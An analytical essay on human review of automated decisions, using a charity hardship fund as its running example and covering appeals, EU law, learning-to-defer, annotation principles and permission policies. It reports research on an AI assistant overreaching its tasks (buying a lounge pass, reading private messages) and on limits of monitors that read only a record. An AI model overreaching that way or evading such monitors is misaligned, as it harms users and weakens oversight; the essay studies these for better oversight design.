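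A critic could fairly point out that Anthropic wrote the document that gives its own processes the final say on safety, and that most people affected by its models never consented to this. Anthropic mentions government regulation and internal checks, and says it hopes to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust. It also concedes that it may be restricting a model whose values are trustworthy. The main reason for giving its processes priority is that nobody can yet verify a model's values, so that priority should weaken as verification improves, though role-reversibility would still be a reason to prefer human judges.

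Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic's revised usage policy takes effect on 12 November 2026. When an organisation uses Claude in decisions that affect people's finances, livelihoods or access to essential services, as the charity's decision does, the policy requires it to have qualified human oversight and to tell the people affected that it is using AI.

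### Answering for a verdict without a criterion

The right to decide is easier to accept when someone answers for how it is used. The caseworker can't defend a refusal by citing a rule, but she can answer for much of her conduct. The director can check whether she read the whole file, whether she phoned the landlord when the dates didn't match, and whether she was related to the applicant.

The charity can also review her verdicts in bulk. Suppose it allocates files at random, her colleagues approve 40 per cent, and she approves 40 of her 200. If she judged as they do, she would have approved about 80, and chance would rarely shift that number by more than 14. The trustees can then ask her to account for the pattern without proving any single verdict wrong. She might persuade them that her colleagues are too generous. But if they conclude that she was too strict, about 40 people have lost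 grants that somebody else would have given them, and nobody can say which of her 160 refusals those were. The fair remedy would be for another person to decide all 160 again.

An appeal gives an individual the same remedy. A court of appeal often looks for an error in the reasons, which it can't do when there are none. A second caseworker can still read the file and decide. Whether this improves the decisions depends on who hears the appeal. Suppose there are 100 applicants, 40 of whom should receive a grant. Each caseworker has an 85 per cent chance of deciding any file correctly and judges independently, and everyone who is refused appeals.

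| Who hears the appeals | Deserving people refused | Undeserving people paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| One other caseworker | 0.9 | 16.7 | 17.6 |
| A panel of three, by majority | 0.4 | 12.1 | 12.5 |

If people can appeal to one colleague, the charity pays about five deserving people it had refused, but also nearly eight it was right to refuse. This is because many more people are rightly refused than wrongly refused, and each of them gets another chance to be paid by mistake. A panel of three makes fewer such mistakes, so it reduces the total number of errors. The charity might still prefer a single colleague to no appeal if it thinks turning away a deserving family is much worse than paying an undeserving one. It would do better still if people with weak cases tended not to appeal.

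Finally, the trustees can take the work away from her. They don't need a criterion for that either, only a loss of confidence that they can defend. But they have to base removal on a pattern of verdicts rather than one bad outcome, or caseworkers will start making decisions to keep themselves out of trouble. The weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study released fewer people after somebody else's case had gone badly, and a frightened caseworker might similarly approve fewer grants.

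### The person nearest the machine

It is reasonable to make someone answer for a decision only if she had some control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people who supervise automated systems can be blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. She named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, although an indicator on their control panel had led them to think that a stuck-open valve was closed.

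A later case is less clear-cut. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, whom police accused of watching a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If the police were right, she was at fault. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a car and almost never had to intervene, and it had limited the car's automatic emergency braking.

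A reviewer with no stated criterion is especially exposed to blame. An official who refuses someone for earning more than £15,000 can point to the rule if journalists question the decision. If the caseworker confirms a refusal and the family ends up homeless, anyone can say she should have seen that the hardship was exceptional, and she will have no document to prove otherwise. The record will show only that she clicked "confirm", even if the charity gave her only two minutes for each file.

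Ben Green extended the criticism from individual accidents to public policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to perform this oversight, and that requiring it therefore legitimises flawed and controversial tools. An agency can answer complaints about a biased system by pointing out that a person always makes the final decision. Both the agency and the system's vendor can then avoid responsibility for how the system works.

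The evidence on weak review is more mixed than this suggests, since the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have worked well with a risk score. But Green's remedy doesn't depend on every reviewer being poor. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would make it show that using one is appropriate and that research supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public and its representatives would then have a chance to reject the plan. At the charity, the trustees would have to produce evidence that the caseworker improves on the system's proposals before telling applicants that a human being had considered every case.

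### What European law requires

European law has begun to consider more than whether a person is present. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

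An organisation might try to avoid the article by having someone approve whatever the system proposes. Under guidance adopted by European data protection authorities, a token gesture isn't enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in December 2023 in the case of SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend.

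In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A caseworker might be able to give that kind of explanation even without being able to define the standard they used.

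However, these rights concern automated decisions. If the charity operated in the EU and its caseworker truly decided each case herself, neither Article 22 nor the accompanying right to an explanation would apply. The GDPR would then require less explanation for her decisions than for the software's. Public authorities often have a separate duty under administrative law to give reasons, but private charities generally don't. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes the European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR as still under negotiation.

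Article 14 of the AI Act deals with oversight more directly. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, reverse or stop what the system does. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require overseers to state the standard they apply.

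These duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review, it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

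Article 86 comes closest to requiring the human to give reasons. If an organisation makes a significant adverse decision about someone based on the output of a high-risk system, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system. Its starting date is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a postponement of sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 14 but not Article 86. On that basis, Article 86 would have applied since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

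The charity would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, which cover decisions about essential benefits made by public authorities or on their behalf. If a council hired the charity to run its hardship fund, a refused applicant could eventually use Article 86 to ask for the main elements of the decision. The charity could tell him that the system had proposed refusal, that the caseworker had agreed, and which facts she had considered. He might then ask why those facts did not amount to exceptional hardship, and the caseworker might be unable to answer.

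## Does asking a human close the formalisation gap or move it?

If the caseworker cannot answer the applicant, he can reasonably wonder what the charity gained by asking her. The system referred his file because nobody could define "exceptional hardship", and nobody can define it after her verdict either. A sceptic can go further and argue that the charity needed a definition even to design the referral.

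The relocation objection is that asking a person moves the formalisation gap into the instructions for asking. Software can only hand over a case by following explicit instructions, and whoever writes them must decide when to ask, what to show the person asked, how far to apply her answer to other cases, and whose answer to follow when people disagree. Making any of these decisions well depends partly on what "exceptional hardship" means, which the charity had hoped to avoid formalising by asking a person.

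The objection is probably right if it means only that somebody must always formalise some part of the standard. Deferral could still help, because it would be pointless only if writing the instructions for asking meant formalising as much of the standard as reaching the verdicts would.

### One grant and four instructions

The man who cannot afford to reach his dying father has a slightly higher income than most applicants, small debts and no children. He explains about his father in a letter.

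The charity has set the system to ask the caseworker whenever its confidence is below 80 per cent. The system assesses hardship by income, debts and children. On that basis it is 92 per cent confident that the applicant doesn't qualify, so it refuses him without asking. Somebody chose both the 80 per cent threshold and the facts that determine the system's confidence, and the choice of facts built in the view that hardship means a shortage of money.

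Suppose the system does ask the caseworker. She has no time for long letters, so it sends her a summary under headings that an engineer picked: income, debts, dependants and purpose of grant. It gives the purpose as "travel costs", and she refuses. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs of a system leave identical records, but only one has drifted from its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Similarly, if a man visiting his dying father and a man going to a wedding both appear as "travel costs", the caseworker has no basis for treating them differently, and nor would other caseworkers reading the same summaries.

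Suppose the caseworker reads the letter and approves the grant. A week later, a woman applies for the fare to see her sister before a dangerous operation. Whether the earlier decision covers this case depends on what mattered about the man's. It might have been that someone was dying, that the dying person was his parent, or that he would have no second chance. The caseworker's approval doesn't show which, and she may not know. To learn from her answer, though, the system has to measure how similar two cases are. If it compares only incomes, debts and children, it will treat her approval as a reason to pay other childless men with small debts.

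Finally, her colleague would have refused him. The charity could follow the majority, the more senior caseworker or whoever is on duty. Voting would reduce noise, but somebody still has to decide who votes, and that decision can change the standard. Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria that predicted which academic papers would be widely cited correlated only weakly with those that predicted which would win prizes (rank correlation 0.47). A system that learned from prize juries would therefore learn a different standard for a good paper than one that learned from citations.

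### A rule for when to ask

Researchers have worked out the timing of referrals in some detail, in a field called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that produces the fewest wrong decisions. The system should ask when

P(*M* = *Y* | *X* = *x*) ≥ the largest P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*) over all possible verdicts *y*

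*X* stands for everything the system can read in a file, and *x* for what this particular file contains. *Y* is the right verdict and *M* is the caseworker's verdict. The left side is the probability that she is right about a file that looks like this one. For the right side, the system calculates the probability that each possible verdict is correct and takes the highest. The system should ask her if the left side is at least as large as the right.

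This rule has the same form as the earlier comparison between the caseworker and a system deciding whether to pay, but it also covers decisions with more than two possible verdicts and lets her accuracy vary from one kind of file to another. It doesn't require an explanation of why she is right, which may depend on information the system doesn't have, so in this respect it requires much less than a definition of hardship.

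Asking also takes time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed penalty, β, to the loss from the expert's mistakes. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 whoever makes it, the system should ask the caseworker only when her probability of being right exceeds its own by at least β. If reading a file counts for a twentieth as much as a wrong decision, β is 0.05, and she has to be at least 5 percentage points more likely than the system to be right. To set β, somebody has to compare her time with the harm of refusing a man in real hardship.

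### Who says which verdicts were right?

The system has to estimate both sides of the rule from past files. Mozannar and Sontag's method uses each file's contents, the expert's verdict and the right verdict. Later events can show whether the caseworker was right about an eviction, but not whether hardship was exceptional, so the "right" verdict on hardship has to come from another human judgment.

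The charity could count the caseworker's verdict as the right one. She would then be right by definition, and under the rule, the system would ask her about every file. The charity could instead use her verdict on a second reading months later, but this would measure only her consistency. If it used her colleagues' majority verdict, being right would mean agreeing with them. If she noticed something they had all missed, her score would fall, and the system would learn to ask her less often about such files.

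One of Mozannar and Sontag's datasets relies on agreement in this way. It contains chest X-rays, and for 200 patients the accepted diagnosis is the consensus of three radiologists. A later operation might still show that all three were wrong about a patient, but the charity has no similar way to check a judgement about hardship.

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) is about systems that learn from the answers of the same people who receive the difficult cases. Suppose a charity has ten caseworkers. Eight are always right about parents but right only half the time about childless applicants, and the other two are the reverse. If the system picks a caseworker at random, it gets the right verdict for 90 per cent of parents and 60 per cent of childless applicants. The researchers prove that, in a set-up like this, training the system on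 the caseworkers' answers does not shrink the 30-point gap.

Their remedy is to start with some outside information about which expert suits which case, such as whether the expert's background matches the applicant's. This made their systems more accurate and less biased. But the charity would already have to know that the two dissenters were the ones to trust about childless applicants, and its own records would make them look like the least reliable judges of those applicants.

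The rule can still be useful despite the circularity. Three caseworkers could spend an hour on each of several hundred old files, and the charity could treat their joint verdicts as right. The system would then learn when a quick verdict from one caseworker is likely to match a careful verdict from three. But if the three share a prejudice, the system will treat verdicts that reflect it as accurate. The percentages in the charity example, such as the caseworker's 85 per cent, would also have to come from a source like this.

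### What a poor trigger costs

A trigger is the rule or learned signal that makes a system refer a case to a person. In the earlier example, a tenth of the files were unusual. The model judged 95 per cent of the ordinary files and half of the unusual ones correctly, while the caseworker judged 85 per cent of each kind correctly. The table shows how different triggers would perform on 1,000 files.

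| What the system refers | Files she reads | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 90.5% |
| Every unusual file and nothing else | 100 | 94% |
| Half the unusual files and nothing else | 50 | 92.25% |
| Half the unusual files and a fifth of the ordinary ones | 230 | 90.45% |

A trigger that sends her half the unusual files and no ordinary ones achieves half of the possible improvement. If it also sends her a fifth of the ordinary files, she reads 230 files and the charity ends up slightly worse off than if it had never asked her. On average, each unusual file she reads prevents 0.35 mistakes and each ordinary one adds 0.10. Asking her therefore reduces mistakes only if the trigger sends fewer than 3.5 ordinary files for every unusual one, and this trigger sends 3.6.

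To do better, somebody has to work out what an unusual file looks like. At a hardship fund, many of the unusual files describe a kind of hardship that nobody thought to list. A designer who could describe them all would already have largely defined "exceptional", so the objection that asking a human only moves the formalisation gap is strong here.

### What written principles leave to the annotators

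Language model developers often write down principles to try to rely less on people's unexplained judgments. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much such principles leave open. They used pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared, with 2,354 pairs from Anthropic's public harmlessness data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "protect free speech". For every pair, they asked the language model GPT-4o which response followed each principle better, or whether neither did.

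This sorted the pairs into three groups. In consensus pairs, at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other. In conflict pairs, two principles favoured different responses. "Take an aspirin" might be the more helpful answer to a health question, while "See a doctor" does better at referring people to experts. In indifference pairs, no principle favoured either response.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. The researchers ranked them by which side the human annotators took, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. In the Anthropic data, annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least to helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech. No principle won every time. The general pattern is unsurprising because the dataset was about avoiding harm, but the ranking came from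 the annotators' choices and not from the list of principles.

Annotators also went against a consensus of the principles in 28.9 per cent of such pairs in the Anthropic data and 14.4 per cent in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, which seems too strong. They applied the 21 principles after the annotators had finished, so an annotator who went against them may have been following a different standard. GPT-4o also decided what each principle favoured. When the researchers asked it for its overall preference, it went against the consensus in less than 1 per cent of pairs, so the consensus was nearly the same as GPT-4o's own opinion. Even deciding whether a response endorses cruelty can take judgment, as the researchers acknowledge. Their attempt to measure what the principles left open therefore depended on judgments that a model made without explanation.

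The researchers then tested whether models trained on the annotators' choices ranked the principles in the same order as the annotators. They measured the percentage of pairs of principles that a model and the annotators put in opposite orders. Identical rankings would score 0 per cent, and unrelated rankings would score about 50 per cent.

| Model | Anthropic data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
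| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B language model before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| The same model after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B language model before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| The same model after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models, which score responses during training, largely inherited the annotators' priorities. The language models trained with those reward models did not, and RLHF brought neither language model closer to the annotators' priorities. The result for the language models is less certain because the researchers asked them which of two responses they preferred, and a small model's answer may not reflect what it would write. Llama-3 chose against the consensus about two-thirds of the time in the Anthropic data, which suggests it handled the question badly.

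Writing more principles wouldn't necessarily leave less to the annotators. Buyl and colleagues point out that a new principle may settle some pairs the others didn't cover, but will probably create new conflicts. More specific principles conflict less often but also apply to fewer pairs. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, concludes more generally from the study that when principles don't settle a case, a further judgment has to enter somewhere, perhaps through the annotators' instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the method of combining answers. The final labels don't show where it entered. This is good evidence that the gap moves, but not that it stays the same size, since the annotators did follow the consensus among the principles on some pairs.

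### Is it easier to notice doubt than to resolve it?

A new caseworker often knows that a file is difficult before she has any idea what to do. If a system can do the same, it needs to know less of the standard to decide when to ask than to decide the case. Buyl and colleagues' method gives this reply some support because it identified conflicts between principles without settling which response was better. The Google DeepMind researchers did something similar when they sent humans the sentences on which their AI's repeated answers varied most.

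Sometimes a system can decide when to ask a human without detecting doubt. It can ask before every irreversible action, because recognising that a command deletes a database is much easier than judging whether the deletion is wise. For long tasks, Li and colleagues calculate how often someone should check. If each step has at least a probability *p* of being right when all the earlier ones were, then the probability that *L* steps in a row are all right is at least *p* to the power *L*. With *p* at 0.95, this lower bound is 51 per cent after 13 steps and 49 per cent after 14. Someone who wants at least an even chance of reaching each check without a mistake should therefore check every 13 steps. Setting this schedule doesn't require knowing which steps are doubtful, but estimating *p* requires some way to tell right steps from wrong ones.

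The reply fails when a system is confidently wrong. The man with the dying father looked like an easy refusal because the system's records left out what made his case hard. Annotators overruled the principles in many pairs where the principles all agreed, so a system that asked only when principles conflicted would never have consulted the annotators on those pairs. A system that expects to learn nothing more from people has the same weakness.

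The charity could have the caseworker read a random sample of the files that the system doesn't refer. This doesn't require any definition, but it is an inefficient way to find the missed cases. Suppose the trigger catches half the unusual files and nothing else, leaving 950 files, 50 of them unusual. A sample of 95 would contain about 90 ordinary files and five unusual ones. If her mistakes and the model's are independent, she will disagree with it on about 17 of the ordinary files, mostly because she is wrong, and on two or three of the unusual ones. The charity might eventually see what those two or three have in common, but only if somebody looks closely at all the disagreements.

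### Asking too often on purpose

A designer who can't describe the unusual files precisely could make the trigger broad, such as by referring every applicant who mentions an illness or a death. This works if mistakes on unusual files are more harmful than mistakes on ordinary ones. The trigger that caught half the unusual files and a fifth of the ordinary ones prevented 17.5 mistakes on unusual files and added 18 on ordinary ones. It does more good than harm if the mistakes on unusual files are at least 3 per cent worse on average. The trustees can agree, without measuring hardship precisely, that turning away the dying man's son is at least that much worse than an ordinary mistake.

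But this calculation assumes that the caseworker is as careful with 230 files as she would be with 50. Suppose the extra work lowers her accuracy to 70 per cent on every file. The broader trigger then prevents only 10 mistakes on unusual files and adds 45 on ordinary ones, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake on an unusual file is more than 4.5 times as bad as one on an ordinary file. If she starts approving whatever the system proposes, the broader trigger achieves nothing. It also helps less when mistakes on ordinary files are serious too, as they would be if the fund were so small that a wrongly paid grant left another family without one.

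### Deciding one case and nothing more

The caseworker can decide whether this man gets his fare without deciding whether the woman gets hers. The charity could tell the system to apply each decision to one file only and never to learn from it. The system would then need no measure of similarity, and nobody would have to guess what about the father mattered.

For a few rare and important decisions, applying each verdict only to the case at hand fully settles how far to extend it. When similar files keep arriving, this takes up a lot of the caseworker's time, because she has to decide every one. It also doesn't help the charity treat similar people alike. If she approves the man in March and refuses another son in April, the system has no instruction to point out the difference. Somebody also still has to define what counts as one case. If the man applies again in May because his father is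 still alive, or asks for the fare to the funeral, the March approval may or may not cover the new request, depending on that definition.

Developers who use verdicts for training can't give this reply, because they collect a verdict on one pair of responses to influence millions of others. Buyl and colleagues contrast this with case law, in which precedents develop slowly enough for later courts to review and correct them. A developer can apply an annotator's choice to all of a model's conversations before anyone reviews the choice. Razeghi notes a similar problem within a single conversation, where the way a system settles an early conflict can limit its later options. An agent's user faces a smaller version of the problem when she approves a command and the agent offers not to ask again.

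### When is a moved gap an improvement?

Even if asking a human only moves the gap, it may move it into a rule that people can inspect and correct. The trustees can read an instruction to refer every applicant who mentions a dying relative, whereas they can't inspect a caseworker's sense of what is exceptional. If an applicant objects that the instruction leaves out people whose relatives are missing, the trustees can change it the same day. Li and colleagues similarly allow human standards to enter a system at the design stage or through an institution's procedures, rather than at the moment of decision.

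Razeghi compares this with the law, which accepts discretion as long as it is structured, justified and open to review. According to Harvard's engineering school, in *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden "Alignment Discretion" Shaping AI Behavior*, Buyl and colleagues want developers to publish rules for applying principles, document the discretionary choices in their datasets, and let people review and correct those choices. These proposals are sensible, but while the research showed that annotators' priorities can be measured, it did not show that publishing them leads anyone to correct them.

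The improvement depends on whether anyone can see the instruction's effects as well as its wording. The trustees can read "ask when less than 80 per cent sure" without knowing whom it affects. Many audits of language models would miss such effects too, because they test a model on fixed pairs of responses. Razeghi notes that these audits can't show how often a model writing its own replies would ask a question instead of answering.

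The trustees could also find each part of the arrangement reasonable and still get bad results from the whole. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with a system for flagging hateful and offensive tweets. On its own, the system flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. They added a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet and for whom this gap was 3 points. When a trigger assigned each tweet to the system or the expert by comparing their likely confidence, the combined gap rose to 44.9 points. With a different simulated expert, whose own gap was 8.4 points, the combined gap was 15.1 points.

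The charity would therefore have to check who gets a grant under the whole arrangement, as well as read its instructions. If it finds that the fund refuses childless applicants twice as often as parents, the trustees will have to read some of the refused files and judge for themselves whether the hardship was exceptional, so that they can decide whether those applicants were in less hardship or the arrangement is unfair to them.

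## Should people be asked for reasons or only for verdicts?

The trustees could assess those refused files more easily if the caseworker had noted why she refused each one. The applicant could also dispute a written reason, and the system could learn from it. But asking for reasons could change her verdicts. She might think harder about each file, or give too much weight to whatever is easiest to write down.

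### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' opinions of several strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than did students who simply tasted the jams.

In a second study, 243 students considered which psychology courses to take, and the expert view came from students who had already taken them. One group wrote down reasons, and another rated how much each piece of information about each course influenced them. Both groups' choices matched the expert view less well than a control group's. Giving reasons seems to have had a weaker effect here than with the jams. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the article, students who gave reasons did not differ significantly from the control group in how much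 they preferred the better courses, though they were less likely to register for them. Rating every piece of information tended to make the options look more alike, so a charity that has its caseworker score each file under ten headings may make the files harder to tell apart.

The psychologists' explanation builds on the finding that people often misreport what influenced them. When asked for reasons, people mention features that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, give the example of someone who likes a Monet but can only think to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and a haystack is a boring subject. The caseworker might similarly feel that the man with the dying father should have his fare, write down that he has small debts and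 no children, and then talk herself into refusing.

Wilson and colleagues admit that experts are a questionable standard for jam, since a student who likes a jam the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. They therefore looked at whether people were happy with what they chose. They asked 43 women students to rate five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, and then let each student take one home. Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters. They had believed that nobody would read their reasons, so a wish to impress the experimenter is unlikely to explain the results.

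The researchers think that the reasons changed people's preferences for a while before their usual taste returned. That can't fully explain the results, because students who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied on average than control students who took one, although the groups are too small for this to be strong evidence.

Having to give reasons may be less likely to distort an experienced caseworker's judgement. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. A first reaction also deserves less protection when the decision is about somebody else. If the caseworker's first reaction to a file is a prejudice, having to find a reason might improve her decision.

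### Inspectors who compared their verdicts

Food inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding King County all apply the same written health code, but such codes leave a lot to judgment. They can require "adequate spacing" between foods, for instance (Ho 2017). Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* reports a randomised trial in which half of the county's food inspectors visited businesses in pairs one day a week for about four months. The two inspectors scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. Their separate scores disagreed in 60 per cent of the inspections.

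At weekly meetings, the staff used these disagreements to find the parts of the code that caused the most trouble. Ho then compared the two halves of the staff on more than 28,000 inspections done alone. The inspectors who had worked in pairs recorded 17 to 19 per cent more violations, and their scores appeared to vary less between inspectors.

Besides having inspectors discuss their disagreements, the county wrote standards for common violations that they scored inconsistently, and trained staff to apply them (Ho and Elias 2019, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*). These standards came out of the peer review, which Spangher and colleagues overlook when they cite the trial as a case where peer review reduced disagreement and more rules did not. The trial can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of the written guidance, but it does suggest that talking about particular disagreements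 is a good way to find out which guidance to write. Some of what the inspectors knew must have been unstated rather than tacit.

Nobody had an independent list of the violations in each kitchen, so more recorded violations and less variation don't prove that the inspectors became more accurate. They may have learned to notice problems they used to miss, or they may have agreed to be stricter. Ho and Elias report that substantial differences between inspectors remained. The county was satisfied enough to make peer review routine, with joint inspections every month or two.

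This looks like the opposite of the jam result, but the inspectors recorded a verdict before discussing it, whereas the students analysed their reasons before stating a preference. The two kinds of study differ in many other ways, so the order can't fully explain the opposite results. Still, both are compatible with having the caseworker decide first and explain afterwards.

### Finding the standard by applying it

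The inspectors began with a code, but developers who build products on language models often begin with very little guidance and have to decide what counts as a good output before they can automate the checking. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied developers as they graded outputs and wrote criteria for grading more of them. The developers kept revising their criteria, and looking closely at outputs helped them do it. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and compare it to teachers updating a marking scheme as they come across common errors in students' work.

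The caseworker may work out part of her criterion by deciding cases. This complicates the sceptic's argument, which assumes that she either has a criterion before she opens the file or has none. Asking her can therefore produce a standard as well as a verdict. For example, after forty files she might notice that she treats losses people can recover from differently from losses they can't, a distinction nobody at the charity had thought of when it set up the fund.

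It is also unfair, because she judges the first applicant by a less developed standard than the fortieth. The charity could ask her to review the early refusals once her standard has settled, but it may later change again. Shankar and colleagues warn that criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, so a change to the underlying model can cause more drift. A rise in rents could do the same at the charity by bringing in a new kind of applicant.

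*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, but asks whether this was real drift or a response to quirks of those particular outputs. It considers this more worrying in experts, who had already set criteria from their knowledge of the field, than in ordinary users, who may need to see outputs to discover what they want. The caseworker can't tell by thinking more about the same forty files whether her distinction between recoverable and irrecoverable losses is an insight into hardship or fits those files by accident.

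### Rules in advance or one decision at a time?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes close to testing stated rules against separate verdicts. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

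One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a language model had not already allowed. These included all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each of these, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, to ask, or never to do it.

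| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who set rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action, with a margin of error of 12 points. They also blocked less than the group with model review, but that difference was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other two groups let through 94 and 97 per cent of the necessary actions, and the rate was also high among people who set rules. Setting rules cut the number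 of requests but did not reliably save time.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant asked them about most of the overreach actions, and they approved two-thirds of those it asked about. The experiment therefore mostly compares different ways of reaching a case-by-case decision, and it gives little evidence that people judge better case by case than by rule. Definite rules blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered, a higher rate than any group achieved overall, but the people who chose "never" may simply have been more cautious.

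Yan can't say why people who had set rules approved more. Perhaps they felt they had already taken precautions. The comparison was also not fully random, because Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later to make the group larger. The result was similar without them.

The participants' reluctance to commit themselves is understandable. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, and "always go ahead" would have allowed the lounge pass. Four broad categories can't separate the two, and more specific rules might have done better. But 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked every overreach and no necessary action, though they couldn't have known that when they made the rule.

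Participants also didn't always stick to their earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, they answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group who had answered "never" was later asked to approve that kind of action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They might have seen something in the actual case that the general question left out, as the developers did when they graded outputs, or they might have been approving requests without paying attention. Yan counted these approvals as failures because the action went beyond the task. A traveller who is happy to have $12 of insurance might reasonably disagree. In the charity's case, the money isn't the caseworker's own, so her approval can't settle the matter in the same way.

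### Deciding by comparison with earlier cases

Yan suggests that an assistant could notice a pattern in a person's approvals and propose a narrower rule for them to confirm, such as always allowing messages to a particular friend. The charity could go further and use earlier cases without turning them into a rule. The system would show the caseworker a new file next to a few old borderline ones and ask whether the new applicant's hardship is greater or less than each earlier applicant's. She should pay the new applicant if their hardship is greater than that of someone the charity rightly paid.

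She can do this without a definition of hardship, just as the people who judged English sentences could pick the better of two without knowing any syntax. Comparison also pushes her to be consistent. If she wants to pay a man but thinks his hardship is less than that of a woman she refused in March, she has to change one of the verdicts or find a relevant difference between the two cases. Courts that follow precedent reason in much the same way.

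If the charity has 63 old files ranked by hardship, she can place a new one exactly with six comparisons. She compares it with the middle file, then with the middle file of the upper or lower half, and so on. Each comparison halves the number of possible places, which starts at 64.

The weakest application the charity has ever paid is a poor benchmark for borderline cases, because that grant is more likely than most to have been a mistake. If it was a mistake, everyone slightly worse off than a person who should have been refused will get a grant too, and each new mistake will lower the standard further. The trustees would do better to choose a dozen borderline files that several caseworkers have judged separately. They should also let the caseworker look for comparisons herself, since the system's measure of similarity may leave out what matters.

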